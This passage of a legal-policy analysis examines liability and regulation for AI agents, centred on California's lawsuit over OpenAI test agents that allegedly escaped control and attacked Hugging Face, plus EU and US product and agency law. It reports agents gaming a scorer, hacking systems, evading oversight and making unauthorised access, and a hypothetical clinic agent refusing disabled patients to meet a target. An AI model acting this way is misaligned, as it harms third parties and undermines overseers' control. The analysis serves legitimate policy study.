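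The facts alleged in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* overlap only partly with what OpenAI has publicly acknowledged. No court has made findings on any of the allegations.

| What the state alleges | What is known from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removes safeguards during testing that it uses in released models | OpenAI says it disabled some safeguards in this test to measure the agents' full ability |
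| It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI's own report confirms that staff saw some of the behaviour in May and June |
| It assured the public that its tests were under strict control and constant oversight, which was misleading | A court will have to compare the statements with the practice |
| It failed to follow its own internal policies | No public confirmation |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state attributes the number to OpenAI; there is no public list |
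| Its culture puts growth ahead of safety | A judgement that OpenAI's published reports do not settle |

The state also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Such warnings make it hard for a company to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

California wants an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), civil penalties and an order to remove the nuisance. According to the Associated Press, the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

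The penalties would depend heavily on how a judge counts violations, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control were a single violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Deceptive statements can produce many more violations. In a 2022 case about surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on tens of thousands or more misleading marketing materials and sales communications. The claim that OpenAI misled people about its safety may therefore lead to larger penalties than the attack itself.

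OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It cited the technical and independent reports it had published, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. It also promised to keep working with the attorney general's office, although the state disputes how fully the company has answered the subpoenas.

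The defence that other companies have the same problem is weaker than it may sound. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a negligence case, tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their cargo barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. The argument works better as a complaint about enforcement, because an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to test as they like.

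### Why these laws can reach a test before release

The AI Act may not cover a test of a model that will never go on sale, and SB 53 requires a report only for certain kinds of harm or deception. The two laws in California's lawsuit avoid these limits because they regulate business practices and nuisances rather than products or models. Running a test is a business practice even if the company never sells what it tests. A nuisance is an activity or condition that affects a considerable number of people, and the authorities can ask a court to end it before it injures anyone. The attorney general also does not have to show that the state itself lost money.

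The Unfair Competition Law also lets claimants sue over "unlawful" practices, which include violations of almost any other law. This is how LASST, a private organisation, could base its civil suit on a computer crime statute. McGuireWoods (2025) describes another suit whose plaintiffs argue that OpenAI competed unfairly because ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. Courts have not yet tested that theory, but it would let a judge apply a licensing rule to a company that no licensing board supervises.

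Nuisance is the more doubtful of the two claims. California has a helpful precedent in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeals court largely upheld an order that three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous, which may be why the state stresses that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it feared nuisance law could otherwise apply to almost any product.

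OpenAI could also argue that its agents attacked particular companies, and that a break-in at Hugging Face does not interfere with a right of the general public. The state's answer is that a future loss of control could put at risk any product or service that depends on a computer or the internet. If a judge accepts this, nuisance law would let the state act on the danger itself, even though most of those computers have never been harmed. It would also give developers little guidance. A statute can specify how to isolate a test, whereas a judge in a nuisance case would rule that OpenAI's tests were unreasonable and leave other developers to infer what is allowed.

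### Suing over harm that has not happened

Another lawsuit applies the Unfair Competition Law much more broadly. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They want only an injunction, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they aim to halt further development. Lawyers from LASST and the firm that helped it sue OpenAI are also working on this case.

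The nonprofits begin with harm that has already occurred. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the Hugging Face attack, the false tip to the Philadelphia police, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and a bypassed paywall around vote counts in Georgia. But most of these incidents are minor, and the case depends on treating them as warnings of far worse harm.

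A federal court would probably turn away organisations that fear a future catastrophe, given the Supreme Court's ruling in *TransUnion*. State courts do not have to follow that ruling, so they may be easier to get into. California requires private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law to have lost money or property, but in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify by diverting its staff to deal with the practice it objects to. LASST relies on this kind of loss. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack. An organisation can therefore gain standing through lost working hours and then argue about the loss of control over AI.

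The statute also lets a judge restrain a company that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a court can act before any harm occurs. It is harder to show that developing a more capable model is itself unlawful or unfair. California courts have no single test of unfairness, and one common approach weighs the harm of a practice against its usefulness. For a catastrophe that has never happened, this means estimating a probability on which experts disagree widely, then weighing the expected harm against the benefits of AI in medicine and other fields. A judge may reasonably conclude that this decision belongs to the legislature. The nonprofits would have a stronger case for a narrower order, such as a ban on running hacking tests with an internet connection, because the incidents they list are directly relevant to it.

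PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June for negligence, public nuisance and deceptive practices, among other claims, mostly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If a court grants it, the injunction would in effect impose a requirement that no legislature has passed, but only on OpenAI.

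### What the clinic's patients could claim

Computer crime law would not help the disabled patients whom the scheduling agent turns away. The clinic accepted the update that gave the agent access to medical records, so the agent did not access any system without permission.

Negligence law might help a patient whose illness got worse for lack of an appointment. The clinic owes its patients a duty of care, and whether the supplier does too would depend on the country and the kind of injury. After the incidents of 2026, both should probably have foreseen that an agent given a target for missed appointments and a list of the patients who miss them might avoid booking those patients. But a patient who was refused ten times and stayed well has no injury that negligence law compensates. A patient whose condition got worse would need medical evidence that an earlier appointment would have prevented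 the decline.

If the clinic were in California, the attorney general could treat the refusals as an unlawful business practice on the ground that they violate disability discrimination law, even if no one had fallen ill. The attorney general could subpoena the records of every patient's requests but, like a data protection authority, would first need a reason to investigate this clinic.

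## Liability for defective products and for an agent's acts

Two legal rules can make a company pay for harm without proof that it acted carelessly or on purpose. Under strict product liability, the maker of a kettle that explodes must compensate the person it burns, even if the factory followed every sensible procedure. Under vicarious liability, a courier firm must pay when its driver carelessly hits a pedestrian on a delivery, even if the firm chose and trained the driver well. Neither rule requires a court to determine what anyone at an AI company was thinking. But the person burned must still show that the kettle was defective, and the pedestrian must show that the driver did something wrong.

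### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by defining software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product under the Directive, so an e-book with a dangerous recipe is not covered. The Directive also does not cover free and open-source software shared non-commercially.

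The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. Member states have until 9 December to pass national laws implementing the new rules, and Austria, at least, looks likely to be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill. Until Austria passes a law, people injured there may have to rely on the old rules, because a directive does not by itself bind private companies.

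A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that legislation requires. An agent that never finds the cheapest flight is not defective in this sense, though it may be a bad product. Courts consider the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use, the likely effects of other products used with it, and any ability to keep learning after release.

This test suits goal-directed misbehaviour better than the AI Act's accuracy requirement, because the claimant does not have to show that the agent failed at its task. The European Parliament and Council add in the preamble that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a company cannot avoid liability by stating in its terms that the agent may behave unexpectedly.

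The manufacturer has a defence that could matter a great deal for AI. It is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. Its own ignorance is no excuse if other people knew. After the incidents of 2026, a company's best argument is probably that nobody could have found the particular flaw in its agent. The courts will have to reconcile this defence with the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour. Member states may exclude the defence for some products.

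### Changes after release and problems of proof

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, as manufacturers of nearly all commercial agents can.

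Suppose a household agent is safe when it goes on sale in January, and an update in June lets it turn on a gas heater while nobody is home. If this causes a fire, the manufacturer cannot rely on its January tests. The victim does not have to prove that the update was a substantial modification under the AI Act, or identify the day the agent's behaviour began to drift.

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the company holds the logs. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product malfunctioned in an obvious way or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

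If a case is still too complex to prove after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the damage. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require the claimant to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption about safety rules connects product liability with the AI Act. For example, a court would presume that a high-risk system was defective if it lacked the required logging capability. But the high-risk rules do not apply yet, and few such rules cover other systems. An agent that causes harm while working competently may also show no obvious malfunction, so its victims would probably have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

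### Which damage counts

Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work at all. Victims can also claim for losses resulting from such harm, such as medical bills and missed wages. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage will disappear, and the preamble rules out national caps on liability.

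Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not on their own trigger liability under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent, and that the Directive makes companies that sell agents strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A customer whose agent buys the wrong shares would have to bring a claim under contract law or for negligence.

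Even if the new Directive had been in force at the time of the July attack, Hugging Face could not have used it, because Hugging Face is a company, its servers and data serve professional purposes, and the agents mainly copied data instead of destroying it. OpenAI also never released the main model, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it neither placed on the market nor put into service. A company's first commercial use of its own software in Europe can count as putting it into service, but it is harder to argue that a laboratory test does.

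Even when a victim has a claim, the authorities may learn little from it. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission will keep a public database of them. A case that settles early does not have to appear there, even if the company disclosed thousands of pages about its agent during the proceedings.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. Unlike the product rules, it could have helped victims of discrimination where national law gives them a right to damages. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

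In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, thinks the AI Act is sufficient. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

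In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run experiments that cause harm. The product liability rules support his point, since they exclude business losses and unreleased products. The AI Act does not fill this gap because it gives victims no right to compensation.

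Some of the pressure for new rules comes from outside Europe. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan effort by US senators to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models.

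### Is AI software a product in the United States?

American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, talked with chatbots on the Character.AI app for months and then killed himself. She alleges that the app presented its chatbots as real people and as lovers.

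A federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not so far as they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's explanation that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The judge ruled at an early stage, when courts assume that the claimant's allegations are true. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the design was defective.

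McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) describes similar reasoning in the federal litigation over social media addiction, which had more than 2,200 active cases in February 2026. The judge looked at how the platforms' features function and did not require a product to be tangible.

OpenAI is contesting this approach. In the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California judge ordered that lawsuits alleging ChatGPT caused serious psychological harm be coordinated. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve of these lawsuits and reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service. In suits over a 2025 mass shooting, OpenAI has also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product (reported in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

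AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* objects more broadly that the US Constitution protects what chatbots say as speech, which would defeat most claims against their developers, including negligence claims. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to accept this at such an early stage of the case. The objection is weaker for agents that act, because few people would regard deleting a family's photographs or ordering the wrong medicine as speech.

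Claimants in many states must also show that the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. National Law Review notes that this may be difficult with language models, because nobody can trace an answer to particular code. But much of an agent is ordinary software. A claimant could argue that the developer should have required approval before each purchase, without explaining why the model made the purchase. The court could then order compensation and learn very little about the model.

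### Answering for an agent's acts

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and courts sometimes interpret "in the course of their work" broadly. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returned at night to his ship in dry dock and opened valves that flooded part of the dock. The ship slid off its supports and damaged the dock. The government had to pay because some misconduct by the crew is a foreseeable result of keeping a ship there, even though the sailor was not trying to serve the Coast Guard.

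By similar reasoning, a company that has hundreds of AI agents practise hacking should be liable if they hack the wrong target. But an employer's liability requires someone else to have committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one in law because it is not a legal person. American agency law generally treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

Companies have tried to benefit from this confusion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay. The tribunal based its decision on the airline's own carelessness, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be an employee.

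Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions, and the people and companies behind the programs as their principals, meaning those on whose behalf an agent acts. They argue that courts should therefore judge the programs by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. They also argue that a company that replaces a human with a program should owe the public at least as much care as before.

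Under this approach, a court could ask whether a person who ran the same commands as those used in the attack on Hugging Face would have committed a wrong. If so, OpenAI would have to pay, whatever its staff knew. This seems fair as a rule for compensation. It would be more troubling in a criminal case, where a court could convict a company based on an intention that neither its employees nor its software had.

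It is also unclear whom a court should compare the program with. A medical agent might make half as many mistakes as a careful doctor but might make some that no doctor would. If each unusual mistake leads to liability, the safer agent could still lead to many claims. Employers already pay for individual mistakes by staff who are excellent on average, so this may simply be a cost of using agents.

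A human agent often knows more than the principal, has some discretion and may be disloyal, so employers use bonuses, supervision and the threat of dismissal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. Kolt recommends new technical and legal measures to make AI agents visible to outsiders and to assign liability for what they do.

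Agency law could have a large effect on which AI risks regulators can see, because it often treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows about the agent's work. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in July that they were doing something unauthorised, days before the company's leaders found out. If a court attributed the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, the company could no longer benefit from its ignorance. It is uncertain whether courts will extend the rule to software. OpenAI could also invoke an exception for agents who act against their principal's interests, because its agents were trying to fool the company's own scorer.

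All these rules require someone to establish which agent acted and for whom. Yonathan Arbel and colleagues argue in the forthcoming *How to Count AIs* that this will be unusually hard, because AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge and disappear. They distinguish "thin" identification, which links an action to a responsible person or company, from "thick" identification, which picks out individual agents with lasting goals.

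Thin identification is enough to make a company pay. It makes little difference to Hugging Face whether one agent or 700 attacked it, since all of them were OpenAI's. Thick identification matters if the law is to influence the agents themselves. To do this, Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations" that people would own and AI would run. These corporations could hold property and be sued, so victims would have a named defendant, though it might have very little money.

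### California's AB 316

In American law, someone else's independent act can sometimes break the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the harm. California's AB 316, which LASST cites against OpenAI, stops a company from arguing that its AI system was that independent actor.

The statute does not create a new right to compensation, and it leaves a company's other defences in place. Suppose a property manager's AI agent cancels an elderly tenant's heating contract to save money, and the tenant falls ill. The manager can still argue that the illness had another cause or that the agent's developer was at fault, but not that the agent made its own decision.

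The manager can also argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation. This is close to the forbidden defence that the agent acted on its own, so courts will have to decide how far to allow it. In a negligence case, the argument could protect the manager almost as well as the forbidden defence would. It is less useful against a strict liability claim, where the main question is whether the product was safe.

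### Causation across several companies

A hypothetical agent manages a family's medicines, and the father asks it to reduce the family's spending. The underlying model tends to treat missing information as harmless, and the company that built the agent lets it order cheaper substitutes without approval. A pharmacy tool made by another firm supplies an outdated list of drug interactions, and the father ignores a notification about the order. His adult daughter takes two drugs that react badly together and ends up in hospital, although no single step would have injured her on its own.

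Under the EU Directive, the position would be roughly as follows.

| Party | Why it might be liable | How it might avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's builder** | It manufactured the agent, and answers for defective components that it authorised | The agent was as safe as people could expect, or nobody could have discovered the defect |
| **Model's developer** | A defect in the model made the agent defective | The fault lay in the builder's design or instructions |
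| **Tool's maker** | The tool was a defective component that the builder had authorised | The builder never authorised it, or it supplied only information |
| **Father** | National negligence law may apply | He acted reasonably in relying on the agent |

The daughter can sue the builder without finding out which step went wrong, as long as she can show that the agent as a whole was unsafe. If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any one of them. Her father's carelessness does not reduce what the companies owe her, though it could have reduced his own claim if he had been the one injured.

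Liability for the tool is the most uncertain. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. If the builder listed the pharmacy tool among the agent's approved services, it is probably liable for the tool. If the agent found the tool online that afternoon, the builder did not choose it, although it did design an agent that chooses tools. The daughter may do better to argue that an agent free to rely on unchecked medical information is itself defective.

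*Regulating AI Agents* calls this division of responsibility a "many-hands problem" and doubts that requiring providers to share information will solve it. Joint liability gives the companies another reason to share information. A builder that has paid the whole claim can try to recover money from the model's developer, and will want to produce logs showing that the model was at fault. In many American states, by contrast, each defendant pays only its own share of at least some losses, so a claimant who cannot prove the shares may not be fully compensated.

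The Directive also strengthens the patient's claim in CERRE's hospital example, where an update to one system makes another system's alarm sound too late. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products, so the alarm's maker could not assume that the risk scores would never change. But if each system was reasonably safe and only their unforeseeable combination failed, the patient may have no defective product to sue over.

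### Did the clinic's patients suffer compensable damage?

Most of the disabled patients whom the clinic's agent turns away have no claim under the Directive. Suppose the 40 appointments they would have kept belonged to 40 different people, and that in two cases a doctor would have caught a serious illness in time. Those two people have suffered personal injury. The other 38 have suffered discrimination and perhaps distress, but distress counts only if it amounts to a medically recognised condition.

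The two injured patients would sue the supplier, since the clinic did not make the agent. They could argue that the public expects a clinic's scheduling software not to keep sick people from seeing doctors. The supplier would reply that its product arranges appointments and was not meant to protect health. The patients have the better argument, because the supplier sold the agent to a clinic and could foresee that delays in treatment would be dangerous.

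The supplier could not avoid liability by showing that the agent was harmless before the update, because the supplier provided the update. As in a negligence claim, the patients would need medical evidence, though a court could relax the standard of proof if causation was likely but excessively difficult to prove. The 1985 rules might apply if the clinic bought the agent before 9 December 2026, unless the update changed the agent enough to make it a new product.

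Vicarious liability would add little to the patients' discrimination claim against the clinic, because that claim does not require proof of intent. Agency law could help them sue the supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The alleged agent was the company, so the court did not have to treat software as a person. The clinic's patients could make a similar argument wherever discrimination law covers those who act on a clinic's behalf.

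### Losses too large to pay for

Liability encourages a company to take precautions only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose an AI developer has $5 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance of causing a $50 billion loss. The expected harm is $50 million (0.001 × $50 billion). But the developer cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $5 million (0.001 × $5 billion).

A precaution that removed the risk for $20 million would be well worth taking for society as a whole. But it would save the developer only $5 million in expected liability, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. The same is true of any such precaution costing between $5 million and $50 million. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The problem arises under both strict liability and negligence, and banning caps on liability, as the EU has done, does not solve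 it, because a company still cannot pay more than it has.

Real managers might still buy the precaution to protect their jobs, their reputation or the public. The gap also shrinks for larger companies. A developer with $20 billion in assets would face an expected liability of $20 million, equal to the cost of the precaution. But if the legal rule works only for the richest developers, it gives us little reason to trust the others.

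One response is to make insurance compulsory. An insurer that covered the full $50 billion would charge about $50 million plus its own costs. It could charge far less if the developer took the $20 million precaution, so the developer would save money by taking it. The insurance would have to be compulsory because the developer would not voluntarily pay $50 million to avoid a liability that costs it only $5 million.

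The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's tests before anything went wrong, though regulators would see the results only if the law required the insurer to share them. The main problems are that nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the 0.1%, and that few insurers could pay $50 billion. American nuclear operators, who have had to carry insurance since the 1950s, rely on a shared industry pool to reach roughly $16 billion in coverage, and the law caps their liability at about that level.

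The EU Directive does not require insurance. It lets member states set up compensation funds, preferably without public money, for cases where the responsible company is insolvent. Such a fund would help victims, but it would encourage precautions only if riskier companies had to contribute more.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. In the hypothetical, ordinary liability leaves $45 million of expected harm uncovered. If the developer also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, a court could add $4.5 billion to the damages for that accident, which would raise the developer's expected liability by the missing $45 million (0.01 × $4.5 billion). The developer would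 have just enough money to pay this, so it would have a reason to take the precaution.

The proposal works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate the size and probability of a disaster that has not occurred. It would also face constitutional limits in the United States. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident caused $10 million in damage, the punitive award in this example would be 450 times the compensation.

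## Whether the paradigm or something else limits what regulators see

The claim that legal paradigms determine which AI risks regulators can see rests on three premises:

1. Regulators learn mainly what their law makes reportable, testable or open to challenge in court.
2. Each paradigm settles these things in advance, through the object it regulates, the harms it recognises and the moment at which it requires information.
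3. Some cases of goal-directed misbehaviour, post-deployment change and multi-step harm fall outside what the paradigms cover.

If all three are true, the wrong paradigm is enough to hide a risk. But a risk can stay hidden even under the right paradigm, because a company may never send a report that the law requires, or an official may not have time to read it.

### Information that no law requires

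The attack on Hugging Face counts against the first premise. As far as anyone outside knows, the authorities learned of it when the public did, from Hugging Face's announcement and then from OpenAI's. Anthropic also published its account of how Claude behaved on government websites, though it had no known legal duty to do so.

METR had published a general warning even earlier, in May. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not yet make them very robust. Officials could have read this two months before the attack, but the report named no particular test or target, so it would have been hard to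 act on.

The AI Act also gives outsiders ways to report problems. *Regulating AI Agents* lists alerts from a panel of scientific experts, reports from whistleblowers, and complaints from the public and from companies that build on someone else's model.

Outside information is selective, because victims report what they notice and companies choose what to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so other developers could not learn from them.

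Events without a victim are the least likely to become public. OpenAI staff found the agents' message board in May, but the company published the details only in August, after a much larger incident had drawn attention to its tests. The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about everything regulators know. It is more convincing as a claim about what they learn early and routinely, because a regulator that relies on the news usually starts work after the damage has occurred.

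### Rules that make companies look for risks

Legal categories can change more than the second premise implies. The Commission reads the AI Act's definition of a system as covering agents, and a judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product. Legislators can also amend a statute, though not always to broaden it. New York narrowed its definition of a reportable incident before the law took effect. Amendments are also slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first high-risk rules will apply six years and eight months later.

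A law can also require companies to identify their own risks instead of listing the risks itself. Under this approach, called management-based regulation, a company must also write a plan for controlling those risks, follow it and keep revising it. Coglianese and Crum recommend this approach in *Leashes, not guardrails* because AI has too many uses for fixed rules. For instance, a ban on using race as a variable will not prevent discrimination if the model can infer race from postcodes. A company with a duty to look for discrimination would have to check the model's results as well as its inputs.

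There is some evidence that the approach works in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in American states that made factories plan to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after similar planning rules for food producers. But officials can measure pollution and count sick people without trusting a company's plan. Nobody has an independent count of agents that ignored their instructions, so it would be harder to tell whether an AI company's plan was working.

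Coglianese and Crum accept that, without audits, companies may just "go through the motions". They illustrate the value of an outside reviewer with a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but could not tell what she was, and the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on a phone. They suggest that a reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. Darkness is an obvious condition to test, although this is easier to say in hindsight. A reviewer would have needed more imagination to predict that agents would attack a company to find out how a scorer worked.

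Article 9 of the AI Act and much of the Code of Practice are already management-based, so product safety law can cover harms that no legislator thought of, but somebody still has to decide which companies need a risk management plan. Coglianese and Crum would first ask whether a person doing the same task would face risk regulation. The hypothetical clinic's scheduler does a receptionist's task, and receptionists don't face risk regulation. They would then ask whether the AI adds a new risk and what the worst outcome could be, which here is that a seriously ill patient never sees a doctor.

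That second question might well justify a plan. It never arises under the AI Act, because scheduling is not on the list of high-risk purposes. Management-based regulation therefore answers the second premise quite well for harms, but much less well for the choice of regulated object.

Casper and colleagues make a related distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A duty to register a model or document its risks is a process rule. They argue that uncertainty about AI may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is also a reason to adopt process rules soon, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

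Developers may object that the evidence will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this will happen only if the evidence persuades policymakers, and that policy should work this way. Still, a company that expects the evidence to persuade them will want to record as little as it can, so the rules must specify what it has to record.

### When several laws miss the same risk

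The third premise is about the paradigms together, so showing that one of them misses a risk isn't enough. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside the AI Act's product rules, but California could still use its general business law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, was also examining OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

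How much this overlap helps depends on whether the laws fail for different reasons. Suppose four laws each have a 50% chance of missing a given risk. If their failures are independent, all four will miss it about 6% of the time (0.5^4). But if all four depend on the same victim noticing the harm, and the victim notices half the time, they will all miss it 50% of the time.

The clinic is close to the second situation. Discrimination law, data protection law, medical licensing and negligence could each cover part of what its agent does, but in practice enforcing any of them would probably require a patient to suspect something first. A fifth law that also relied on complaints would add little. Requiring the clinic to compare who gets appointments would add more, even with weaker penalties, because it wouldn't depend on patients suspecting a problem.

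### Staff, pay and computing power

A simpler explanation for what regulators miss is that they have too few experts. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140. Only two of its six units were responsible for enforcing the rules on agents. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, which studies a much narrower set of risks, had 30 staff.

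The Office also pays badly by the standards of the field, as these approximate salaries for technical roles show.

| Employer | Base salary in US dollars |
|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | 52,000–109,000 |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | 126,000–175,000 |
| **METR** | 200,000–340,000 |
| **Leading AI companies, European offices** | 241,000–422,000, with some above 724,000 |

The comparison is rough, because the companies' figures come from websites where employees report their own pay, and METR is based in California. But the British institute is also a public body, and its lowest pay figure is higher than the AI Office's highest. The institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while it is unclear how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs to test advanced models.

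The institute shows what a public body can learn with enough skill and equipment. Its cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 produced direct evidence of goal-directed misbehaviour without needing a statute that defined it.

A lack of staff explains much less about the Hugging Face attack. The Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, so even with a hundred more engineers it could not have made OpenAI hand over its logs in June. Staffing will probably matter more now that the Commission has those powers and must judge developers' safety reports.

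Capacity also depends partly on the paradigm. Product safety law expects manufacturers to check their own goods, so legislators have little reason to pay for officials to do it. An authority that had to approve every model before release would need a much larger staff. But other problems would remain under any paradigm. *Regulating AI Agents* attributes some of the AI Office's vacancies to slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities, and a European licensing authority with the same employment rules would have the same difficulty.

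### What companies withhold

Secrecy is the other main rival explanation for what regulators miss. According to Xinhua's summary of California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators, or at most about a third. The remaining incidents may be much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. Losing control has no agreed definition, so a careful company might count a minor bypass that another would ignore.

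The state then had trouble getting more information. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. Smalley reports that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The state sued about seven weeks after it announced a subpoena, so lack of time might partly explain the thin response.

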